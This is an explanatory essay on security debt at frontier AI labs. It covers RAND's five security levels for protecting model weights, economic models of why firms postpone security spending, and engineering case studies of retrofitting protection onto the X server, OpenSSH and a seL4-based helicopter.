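# Security debt and the difficulty of hardening AI infrastructure that is already running

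## What security debt is and what a frontier lab would have to change

Security debt is protective work that an organization knew about or could have foreseen, put off, and must now do when it is harder or riskier. A start-up with twelve engineers may give them all access to every server with little harm. By the time it has two thousand, its programs and routines all depend on that open access, and restricting it is a large project. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are in roughly this position. They grew within a few years and now hold files that foreign intelligence services have reason to steal.

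The term "security debt" comes from "technical debt." The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt comparison in a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a large financial application, according to his list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. Code that a team ships in a hurry may satisfy the customer, but it slows every later change until somebody rewrites it. "Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt," Cunningham wrote. By October 2008, the blog post *Technical Debt part II* was treating security debt as a separate, "more insidious" kind.

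In security debt, the principal is the outstanding work of fixing a flaw or changing a procedure. Interest is harder to define. Martinez, Quintano and colleagues (2021), in *Security Debt*, reviewed 22 publications and concluded that interest here means accumulating risk, whereas in ordinary technical debt it means extra maintenance. An organization is harmed mainly when somebody exploits the weakness. This definition fits a flaw in a finished product but seems too narrow for a working lab, where the repair also takes more work as more systems come to rely on the unprotected arrangement. In *Security Debt* (2026), ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, takes a wider view that suits a lab better. It counts postponed access reviews and redesigns as well as postponed patches, and includes debt in people and culture as well as in technology.

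Security debt has no agreed equivalent of defaulting on a loan. A breach is the natural candidate, because the full harm then arrives at once. In *Security Debt*, Geer and Wysopal (2013) instead use "bankruptcy" to mean throwing away the old code and starting again, as Microsoft did with version 6.0 of its web server, IIS. They add that some systems have too many users to throw away. The owners of those systems can only put protective software on top, which gives an attacker more to attack.

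Security debt differs from a loan in who can demand repayment and when. A bank agrees the repayment dates in advance, but Geer and Wysopal ask the reader to imagine that an enemy has bought the debt and can call it in at the most inconvenient time. The debtor doesn't know how much it owes or whether anyone has bought the debt. Ordinary technical debt causes trouble quickly, and Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, thinks teams that cut corners for speed start losing time within weeks. But a security shortcut can cause no trouble for years, and so look like good judgment, until an attacker exploits it. If the attacker copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, they keep the model whatever the lab repairs afterwards.

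A lab can reduce its security debt by retrofitting, which means adding protection to systems that people already use. Alternatively, it can build an enclave, a new hardened environment separate from the old one, and move the sensitive work into it.

### RAND's five security levels

How much security debt a lab has depends on which attackers it needs to keep out. A lab that needs to keep out only amateurs may have very little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research institute RAND (2024), sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same attacker classes.

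| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access by broad job role |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware login keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with good access | A few central stores for weights; interfaces that resist copying; no permanent access |
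| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; special-purpose hardware at every connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion | A fully isolated network; nobody works alone; no recovery of lost keys |

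Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and a few principles become stricter at higher levels. One is least privilege, the rule that each person or program has only the access its task needs. At SL1, RAND accepts a handful of roles such as engineering or human resources. At SL2, the security team must track who has access to what and frequently remove access that isn't needed. At SL3, permissions expire unless somebody renews them, which ends standing (always-on) access.

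Zero trust is a design in which the system checks identity and permission for every request, even one from a machine inside the office. RAND ties each security level from SL1 to SL4 to a stage on the zero-trust scale published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

At SL5, RAND calls for an air gap, meaning no network connection between a system and the outside world, for everything except production use. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. If something outside it fails, the weights should still be safe. Much of the work of moving from SL3 to SL5 is shrinking this base until people can inspect what remains. At SL4, RAND stops relying on general-purpose hardware or assurances about software at the critical points. It also calls for four independent layers of defense at SL4, each of which should hold if all the others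 fail, compared with two layers at SL3 and eight at SL5.

The levels are a calibration aid, and RAND says they are not a standard. They are based on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A lab that implements every SL4 measure therefore has good reason for confidence in its security but is far from having proof of it.

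*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's newsletter from 2026, puts labs at roughly SL3, though this is one outsider's judgment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5. In 2024, RAND called SL5 impossible at the time because some of the equipment did not exist. That part of the gap isn't really debt, because labs can't put off installing equipment that hasn't been built.

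### The parts of a lab

The research cluster is a large pool of AI chips on which staff train models and run experiments. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes one that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses Kubernetes, a common program for spreading jobs over many machines. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* mentions role-based permissions and separated networks, which restrict access to the cluster. But OpenAI wrote that researchers need enough access to be productive, and most of the security problems come from that need.

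A lab also runs several other systems around the cluster. A shared code repository holds programs that many teams edit and reuse. Notebooks are interactive pages where a researcher runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries again. Checkpoint storage holds saved models. The serving fleet is the set of machines that answer customers. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) points out that model weights have to be online for both serving and research. Staff reach all these systems from laptops, so the credentials on a laptop are worth stealing.

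Outside vendors supply chips, cloud space, software and contract labor, and some have access to a lab's systems. In April 2026, according to the same newsletter, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now pose a risk too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to the code may show employees restricted material they have no right to see.

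### One checkpoint, from training job to experiment

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a training job saves as it goes, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. A frontier model's checkpoint can be a terabyte or more. Suppose a lab has always chosen the convenient option.

The training job runs on a popular machine learning platform that depends on many outside software packages, any of which could in principle read the weights. At SL4, only software that has passed a thorough security review may run on machines with access to the weights. RAND doubts that the popular platforms would pass, because they depend on so much other code, and expects that securing them or building a replacement would take very significant effort. Changes to the code that handles the weights would also have to wait at least 24 hours, so that several people could see them and object. At SL5, training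 moves onto the isolated network, and all software must come from inside the lab or from an extremely reliable source.

Next the job writes the checkpoint to shared storage. The convenient default is a folder that the whole research group can read, and copies soon multiply. The evaluation team has one, another sits on a faster server, and somebody made a third and forgot about it. Under RAND's SL2, a lab may keep untracked copies as long as it searches for them and applies the same rules to each. SL3 allows only a small number of central stores.

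At SL4, each store sits in a physically separate setup, and hardware such as a low-capacity cable limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests capping the total across all of a setup's connections at about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. One of the arrangements RAND offers at SL3 would let fifty researchers each take out a gigabyte a month, or 600 gigabytes a year in total. The experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some expecting them to hardly affect legitimate work and others expecting severe harm to it.

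A researcher who wants to know why the model gives a strange answer will, by default, open a notebook, load the entire checkpoint with one line of code, inspect any numbers she likes and save an altered version in her own folder. SL3 already rules this out, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. She would have to use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Certification is tricky, because even a function that returns a single weight can expose all of them if a short loop calls it enough times.

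At SL4, her request passes through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only simple commands, such as running the model or fine-tuning it. If her experiment needs the raw weights, under SL5 she must go to the isolated network in person, with a second authorized person and without a phone. Several people must approve her results before they leave on small-capacity media, and all users together can take no more than 50 gigabytes out of the network each month. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is stricter with AI agents and keeps experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

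### Four sources of difficulty

The shared folder is hard to move because training jobs, evaluation scripts, backups and the serving fleet are all built to read the checkpoint from the same place at full speed. A low-bandwidth connection would make them all fail together, including those written by people who have left the company. This is a small version of Geer and Wysopal's system that is too big to replace. It is also the best argument for a separate enclave, since the old arrangement can keep running while the new one is built. The work still has to move to the enclave eventually, and whatever depended on the old folder will have to change then.

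Accumulated access takes time to clean up because someone has to find out who still needs each permission, though revoking one takes a single command. People change teams and projects end, but their permissions stay, a build-up called privilege creep. RAND's figures for SL3 suggest a rough target of no more than 100 people with output-limited access to run their own code on the weights, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Some of the experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others thought a cut like that unnecessary or unworkable.

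Old tools are a separate problem that cleaning up permissions doesn't solve. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) requires full access to the weights, so it fails even SL3, and someone has to write substitutes. For SL5, RAND would like a sealed hardware module that can run and fine-tune a model but can never output its weights. It knew of no existing example.

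A frontier lab would also have to change its researchers' habits. For a researcher used to testing ideas from home late at night, working under SL5 will feel like a different job. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting a lab's research know-how to cause more strain than protecting its weights. A lab can lock a file in one place, but techniques are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, so protecting them means restricting how people talk and travel.

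The four measures are hard to carry out independently. A lab can't withdraw full access to the weights while the only tool for the job requires it, and it can't retire the tool while a dozen teams rely on it for their regular work. This is a reason to distrust any estimate that assesses each measure separately and adds up the results.

Several kinds of evidence help show how long such a change takes and what it disrupts, and each fills some gaps in the others. Economic models can show when delay is worthwhile, given their assumptions. Engineering trials provide measured figures for adding protection, usually to one piece of software at a time. Counts of unfixed flaws and unused permissions show the size of a debt but not what removing it would break. Government audits and company histories follow whole organizations over years, but mostly organizations that do other work. The labs' own disclosures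 concern the right organizations, but the labs have an interest in looking secure. Laws on vetting staff limit what an employer may do, whatever its engineers can build. Experts have directly estimated how long a frontier lab would need to reach SL5, but no lab has reached it yet, so there is no real case to check their estimates against.

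## Economic models of putting security off

A fast-growing company can have sound commercial reasons for leaving security until later. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson traced these reasons to the economics of software markets. A product is worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy costs a great deal to make, and later copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have built their work around a product also find it expensive to switch, which economists call lock-in. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so releasing a product early matters more than making it secure first. Anderson described the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational in many of these markets.

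Security can also drive away the people a young product most needs. Anderson pointed out that the access controls in Microsoft's Windows NT often made no difference, because most applications ran with an administrator's full powers. Enforcing the controls would have made life harder for the outside programmers whose applications made Windows worth buying. According to Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), vendors commonly ignore security while they build their market position, then add too much later to lock customers in. Researchers at an AI lab are in much the same position as those programmers. The lab depends on them, strict controls slow them down, and a competitor would gladly hire them. Lock-in is probably a weaker motive for labs, since many customers can switch to another lab's model fairly easily.

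A company also has less reason to prevent harm that falls on somebody else. When an American bank customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and had widespread fraud. Anderson found that American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security, so liability seems to have changed how well banks spent their money. Models that include only the size of the security budget will leave out this effect.

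Most start-ups fail, and a company that has closed never has to pay off its security debt. Suppose a control costs $1 million to build at the start, and the company has a one-in-ten chance of lasting long enough to need it. Leaving aside any breach in the meantime, waiting has the lower expected cost unless adding the control later costs more than $10 million. A start-up that builds security early may also spend the money on a product it abandons a year later. Both arguments for waiting weaken as the company succeeds. Once its chance of survival reaches nine in ten, waiting is cheaper only if adding the control later costs less than about $1.1 million, and a company can easily pass that point without noticing, as Twitter and Zoom did.

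### How much protection is worth buying

The standard model of security spending comes from two accounting professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect. If the firm does nothing, an attack will succeed with probability *v*. Spending *z* dollars lowers that probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Their simplest formula for this is:

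*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*az* + 1)^*b*

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how much protection a dollar buys. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks at all. The firm chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

It should therefore keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. For the formula above, that happens at:

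*z*\* = [(*vbaL*)^(1/(*b*+1)) − 1] / *a*

If an attack is certain, *L* is the loss itself. With *b* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and *a* = one per million dollars, the best spending is then √(*L*/2) − 1, where spending and *L* are both in millions of dollars.

| Loss from a successful attack | Best spending | Chance that the attack still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Nothing | 50% |
| $100 million | $6.1 million | 7.1% |
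| $1 billion | $21.4 million | 2.2% |
| $10 billion | $69.7 million | 0.7% |

A start-up with $2 million to lose should spend nothing on security. If it grows until it has $100 million to lose, it should have about $6.1 million worth of protection, and any shortfall is its security debt.

Now suppose the same breach would cost society $10 billion. The firm still spends $6.1 million on security because it counts only its own loss, while the best amount for society is about $70 million. At the firm's level of spending, society's expected loss is $707 million. Spending another $64 million would cut that loss by $636 million, but the firm would pay the full amount and get very little of the benefit, so its managers could stop at $6.1 million without making a mistake.

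Gordon and Loeb's best-known finding is that, for this formula and one other, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect with no extra protection. When *b* = 1, the limit is 25 percent, and the firm with $100 million at stake spends only 12 percent of its $50 million expected loss.

The ceiling depends on the two formulas. Suppose instead that each dollar removed the same amount of risk, and that removing almost all of it took $45 million. Against an expected loss of $50 million, the firm should spend nearly $45 million, or about 90 percent of the expected loss. Later theorists have found breach functions that satisfy Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions but make the optimal spending higher than the ceiling.

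Gordon and Loeb also assume that new protection has no fixed cost, which suits a firm adding to its existing defenses but not a lab building a separate enclave. In the example, the firm with $100 million at stake gains about $37 million when it spends the optimal amount. If the enclave costs more than that before it protects anything, the firm should build nothing, even though society would gain billions.

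In their other formula, extremely vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm does better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. A firm with a large enough security debt therefore has a reason to leave it in place.

The model covers a single period, so it cannot show an AI lab's retrofit getting more expensive as other systems come to depend on the old arrangement. Krutilla et al. (2021) extended the model over time. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because decision makers facing a loss that large would pay extra to avoid the risk. The loss in the $10 billion row may be too large for the model, in which case the row probably understates the right amount to spend.

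### Waiting for the first attack

A firm can also postpone a security investment because it may learn in the meantime whether it needs the protection at all. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn published this case for waiting in 2003. They borrowed it from the theory of real options, which puts a value on being able to postpone an investment. Gordon (2007) summarized it in his testimony to Congress, *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*.

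In a simple example, a control costs $6 million, and there is a 40 percent chance that attackers are interested in the firm. If they are, breaches will cost it $8 million this year and $8 million next year unless the control is in place. Never buying the control has an expected cost of $6.4 million, slightly more than buying it now. But the firm can also wait a year and buy the control only if somebody attacks. Waiting costs $14 million if attackers are interested and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is $5.6 million, the lowest of the three.

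Delaying a security investment is worth more to a firm when it knows less about the threat. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, conclude that firms that share information about attacks should invest sooner, because they have less to learn by waiting.

In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore apply similar reasoning to a firm with many possible weaknesses. Each threat has its own defense, and the firm doesn't know which weakness the attacker will find easiest to exploit. It can pay for every defense in advance, or it can wait for an attack to reveal the weakest point, fix that, and wait for the next one. Fixing only what has been attacked can cost less, even though some attacks succeed. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include security engineering done before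 release. That engineering reduces the firm's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs, so the firm has less reason to wait.

All of this assumes that the firm still has something to protect after the first attack. Suppose instead that the whole $16 million loss in the example above comes with the first breach. Waiting a year then costs at least $6.4 million on average, as much as never buying the control, so the firm should buy it immediately. The theft of model weights is close to this case because the thief keeps the copy, but a lab that loses one model can still protect the next, and an old model loses commercial value as better ones appear. However, a model that can help somebody build a weapon may stay dangerous long after it has lost its commercial value.

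Waiting also fails when protection takes too long to put in place. If a firm is warned *W* months before a serious attack and the control takes *T* months to put in place, the firm is exposed for *T* − *W* months. Buying a control off the shelf may take weeks, but reaching SL5 would take years on most expert estimates. It's hard to think of a warning that would come that early and still be convincing.

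A lab that waits for an attack before it acts may get no warning, and could still be waiting after its model weights have been stolen. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that victims never detect most attacks by states. He compares target lists in leaked National Security Agency records with the attacks that have become public, and says most of the targets never appear among them.

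### What breaches have cost companies

The evidence on ordinary companies mostly fits the models. Gordon and colleagues studied major breaches at the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. After such breaches, companies often earned noticeably less that year and often replaced senior executives, but the long-term financial effect was usually not significant. They also raised security spending immediately. Target, for example, brought forward a plan to spend about $100 million on payment cards and card readers with security chips.

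Executives interviewed for the same project said they spent between 3 and 12 percent of their information technology budgets on security. They gave little or no thought to harm outside the firm, as the worked example assumes. A survey also found that firms with a recent major breach tended to spend a larger share on security. These findings look much like wait-and-see, but they can't show whether the firms had weighed the value of waiting or had paid no attention until something went wrong.

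Gordon cites a 2003 study that found many breaches had no statistically significant economic effect, though others had very large costs. A manager could reasonably conclude from this that a typical breach is survivable and that heavy spending in advance is a poor investment.

The results are much weaker evidence about AI labs. Four companies is a small number, and researchers can study only the breaches that somebody discovered. A share price reflects what investors expect the company itself to lose. If a foreign government copies a model and uses it, most of the harm may never appear in the lab's accounts. Measured costs can therefore be low even when other people suffer great harm, and these low costs help explain why a company would leave that harm out of its budget.

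### Externalities and racing between AI labs

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, expects labs to spend too little on security for two reasons. The first, which Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is that a lab bears only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its systems. If a foreign state plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) to use during a war, for example, the lab's peacetime profits don't change. The second is that American labs compete intensely, and a lab that invests heavily in security when its rivals don't will fall behind them.

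To size that disadvantage, Ladish guesses that SL5 might take about a third of the total budget of an AI company, or of the AI division in a larger one, though he says the figure isn't well calibrated. If Gordon and Loeb's ceiling applied, a lab could justify spending a third of its budget only if it expected to lose at least 90 percent of that budget without the extra protection. Few boards would believe this about their own losses, even if they thought the danger to everyone else was much greater. Ladish expects existing incentives to get labs to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

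Having more labs makes this worse, because each one is another possible target. Anderson and Moore compare security to a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the city's safety depends on the laziest family. If several labs have models of similar ability, a spy who wants that ability can steal it from the least protected lab. A careful lab still keeps its own secrets, but it does less for the rest of the world than its spending suggests.

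A weakness of the race argument is that competition also gives labs a reason to protect their model weights. Weights are among the most valuable things a lab owns, and a lab whose weights leak may lose its lead to whoever takes them. Some spending has followed. By Ladish's account, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024. That growth is consistent with Gordon and Loeb's formula, in which a firm's security spending rises with its own stake, but more slowly than the stake.

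The evidence that racing has held security back comes mainly from former employees. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, cites former staff of frontier labs who described a lax approach to security and a wish not to slow progress. They are well placed to know, though those who leave unhappy may not be typical. Nobody has measured how much more a lab would spend on security if it had no rivals.

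### Changing the incentive

If labs defer security because the harm falls on others, one remedy is to make them pay for that harm. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a fine after a breach raises *L*, the firm's loss from the breach. But a firm worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, even if the fine is $10 billion, so in the worked example it will spend about $21 million on security and leave the rest of the risk to society. This limit is an argument for requiring protection in advance.

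Mitch and colleagues examined seven American compliance regimes that try to change firms' incentives. They cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and two kinds of sensitive information held by government contractors. Some use penalties, while others make security a condition of something firms want, such as a government contract. A common standard can also reduce competitive pressure, because a firm that trusts its rivals to meet the same requirements loses less by meeting them itself.

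The electric grid shows how slowly this can happen. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body to promote voluntary standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress didn't allow penalties until 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The industry had waited for repeated failures before fixing the weak link, though society could at least recover from the damage.

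Legal authority doesn't guarantee good enforcement. The office that enforces the health records rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose. The chemical plant program went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and the program's legal authority expired in 2023. A badly chosen rule can also reduce security. In one of the models by Gordon and colleagues, a firm with a fixed budget already divides its money in the best way, so a rule that makes it spend more on one measure leaves too little for the others. An AI lab rushing to comply with an outdated checklist might underspend on other measures in the same way.

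Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI: legally enforced standards, security as a condition of selling to the federal government, industry certification, and voluntary cooperation. They expect legally enforced standards to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. They could not determine which existing regime protects best because too little information about the regimes' security performance is public.

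Nevo proposes spending money now so that labs can secure a model faster later, which keeps some of the value of waiting. The US government would help develop the tools for SL5 without requiring labs to use them immediately. It would also build small, highly secure pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. If a lab discovered after training that a model was too dangerous to leave in its ordinary systems, it could move the model there. This reduces *T* in the earlier condition, so a shorter warning would be enough. Nevo argues that having these tools ready would not by itself slow AI progress, but he expects the full-scale secure data centers that would follow to cost tens of billions of dollars.

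## Engineering trials of adding protection to existing software

Gordon and Loeb's model takes the price of protection as given. Engineers have added protection to a few existing, widely used programs and recorded the work it took. These programs are much smaller than a frontier lab's systems, but the trials show which parts of a retrofit are quick and which are slow.

The engineers were aiming for complete mediation, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a system checks every access to every object for permission, because an attacker needs only one unchecked route. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised keeping a design as small and simple as possible, so that it is easier to confirm that no unchecked route remains. They had no complete method for large systems. In a passage that Bartoli quotes in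 *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, they wrote that even systems built with security in mind had flaws that let people get around the controls.

An organization could instead look for holes and patch each one it finds. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) looks back at an early evaluation of Multics, an operating system designed with security as a main goal. The evaluation found significant vulnerabilities, but Karger and Schell gave considerably more weight to its finding that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism itself, for example through a trap door, a hidden way past the checks. Patching is a poor defense against such subversion because each patch removes one flaw without showing how many remain, and a search for honest mistakes may well miss a trap door made to look ordinary. High assurance, meaning protection with evidence strong enough to rely on against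 a skilled and well-funded attacker, requires showing that no way past the protection remains.

According to a reader's notes on *Thirty Years Later*, another advantage of Multics was that every customer received the security features, so people who wrote applications for it made sure they worked under the controls. A retrofit can't recover this advantage, because when a system ships without controls, other code comes to rely on open access, as in the example of the shared checkpoint folder, and adding a check breaks that code. This is architectural lock-in, the code equivalent of the customer lock-in that Anderson described.

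### Finding every place that needs a check

The X server is the program that draws windows on many Unix and Linux screens. Its designers wanted programs to cooperate, so they didn't isolate one program's windows from another's. A hostile program could change the contents of somebody else's window, and a user could cut text from a top-secret window and paste it into an unclassified one.

Engineers had to put the checks in the X server's own code, at each place where it performs a sensitive operation. The operating system has access only to the messages going to and from the X server, and it is hard to identify a paste from those. Enforcing the rules in the operating system would have meant adding the X server's conventions to it, and engineers would still have had to change the X server. Each check depends on which program made the request and for which window, so the engineers also had to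 attach security labels to both.

*Retrofitting Legacy Code for Authorization Policy Enforcement* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2006) reports that the US National Security Agency began adding protection to existing software by hand in early 2003 and took about two years. In thesis slides with the same title, Ganapathy gives a similar figure for Linux Security Modules, a framework of permission checks that programmers added by hand to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Even after that work, researchers found routes through the kernel with no check, and others where an attacker could swap the object after the check but before the kernel used it.

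Ganapathy and colleagues built two tools to speed up the search for places that need permission checks. For example, a developer opens a window while the first tool records what the server does, then records a different action, such as closing the window or typing in it. Whatever appears only in the first recording is probably part of opening a window. Comparing recordings reduced several thousand entries to an average of about 15 for a person to study. The first tool then searches the source code for the same pattern, and the second inserts a permission check at each match.

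With the tools, the job took a few hours of manual work. Comparing that with the two years the manual project took overstates the savings, because the team reused that project's list of 59 sensitive operations and covered only the 22 that concern windows. A developer also still had to connect the checks to a policy. For one operation, the first tool picked out 20 functions when only 10 performed it, though an unnecessary check usually wastes only a little time. The tool can also miss an operation that happens along a path nobody recorded, which is more serious because a missing check leaves the kind of hole the kernel had.

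The new server blocked both of the attacks described above. On 25 benchmarks, it ran 2 percent slower on average and 18 percent slower at worst. The team measured this with every request approved automatically, so a complicated policy could slow the server further.

Automated tools can evidently do much of the searching, but someone who understands the system still has to decide which operations are sensitive. At a lab that grew quickly, the person who understood a given piece of code may have left.

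### Moving the sensitive operations behind a small guard

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network, so it must accept data from strangers. In its original design, the process that handled each connection also held superuser powers, which allow a program to do anything on the machine. A single programming error could give an attacker those powers. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the program in two, a technique they called privilege separation, rather than trying to find every error.

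After the split, a small process, the monitor, keeps the superuser privileges. A second process handles all the network traffic without special privileges, and can see only an empty folder until the user has logged in. It sends the monitor a request when it needs a privileged operation. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds, and shuts down if it receives any other. The unprivileged process never gets the server's private key. It sends the monitor a value to sign and receives the signature.

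The team changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 more. Logging in took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences were within measurement error. About a third of the code, including third-party libraries, still ran with privileges.

The hardest part was login, when the unprivileged process has to take on the user's identity. Unix doesn't allow that without superuser powers, so the team ended the process and started a new one with the same memory, including the half-finished state of a compression library. "Exporting state is messy," they wrote. They would have had to rewrite the library if it hadn't let outside code manage its memory. A small change to one program can easily depend on a detail like this in someone else's program.

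Provos and colleagues found that privilege separation would have contained earlier security holes in OpenSSH. One was in the compression library, so auditing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Old flaws are a fairly easy test, since the designers knew about them. But privilege separation also contained new holes that researchers found around the time the team was writing, including one that would otherwise have let an attacker take over the machine without logging in. Privilege separation is now mandatory in OpenSSH.

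The split doesn't stop an attacker from overloading the machine or looking for errors in the monitor. The team estimated that two-thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra powers, but the estimate assumes errors are spread evenly through the code.

A larger trial applied the same idea to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. In 2013, professional attackers working for DARPA, the US defense research agency, broke into the helicopter's software and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes how Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer under DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program.

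The new foundation was seL4, a very small operating system kernel that keeps programs apart except where the designer allows a connection. Researchers had proved mathematically, with a computer checking every step, that seL4's code does what its specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

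The engineers went in four steps:

1. They put the whole existing system, Linux included, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it made the next step possible.
2. They divided the system into several parts, each isolated from the others, and allowed only the narrow connections that the parts needed.
3. They rewrote the parts that handled communication, encryption and mission commands, using a programming language that rules out many common errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux.
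4. They worked out what an attacker could still do after taking over each part. Somebody who controlled the network component, for instance, could corrupt messages but couldn't forge a command, because the messages were encrypted.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew itself with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attackers had seen all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's partition. The attackers compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the flight. According to Andronick (2019), the same program also retrofitted an autonomous US Army truck.

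Klein and colleagues say that engineers can now build such systems for less than traditional testing costs. They helped develop the technology, and their claim covers only systems whose structure suits it. The claim also excludes the 20 person-years already spent on seL4. About four years passed between the successful attack and the test flight, and around ten organizations took part. Some of that time went into tools that the next project could reuse.

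In 2019, Heiser's *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* listed three remaining limits of the proofs: nobody had yet verified how the kernel starts up, the proofs treated the memory hardware only in simplified form, and they didn't rule out timing channels, in which a program leaks information through how long it takes to do something.

In both projects, the engineers found the few operations that mattered for security, moved them behind a small trusted component, and left most of the remaining code unverified. This avoids much of the architectural lock-in, because old code can run as before inside its compartment and engineers have to rework only the connections that cross the new boundary.

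### When every component needs the secret

Klein and colleagues expect diminishing returns when security depends on too many trusted components or on very large ones. Training an AI model is close to such a case.

OpenSSH uses its private key for one brief operation, and the resulting signature doesn't reveal the key. During AI training, by contrast, the chips repeatedly read the model weights, calculate corrections, exchange results and change the weights. The training framework, the chip drivers, the networking software and the code that saves checkpoints all handle the weights directly, so a boundary around everything that touches them would contain most of the system. Researchers also rewrite much of this software all the time, so the code that has to be trusted would keep changing.

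Speed is another obstacle. Provos and colleagues weren't surprised that OpenSSH ran as fast as before, because the two processes never pass large amounts of data to each other. But a training job moves enormous amounts of data, and it would probably become very slow if every use of the weights had to go through a separate monitor.

Answering customers is an easier case. A customer needs the model's reply, not its weights, so a lab can put the model behind a narrow interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. The lab still has to trust the large amount of code that runs the model, but it can keep the billing system, the website and the customer's account outside the interface. Many evaluations would fit the same arrangement, but interpretability research mostly wouldn't, because researchers want to see the numbers inside the model.

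For training, a lab can leave the whole job inside one compartment and limit the data that leaves it, as RAND proposes. This is weaker protection than the helicopter had. An attacker who took over the helicopter's camera partition gained little, because the engineers had moved the encryption keys elsewhere. In a training cluster, the untrusted code holds the model weights the attacker wants, so the attacker might send them out over any permitted connection.

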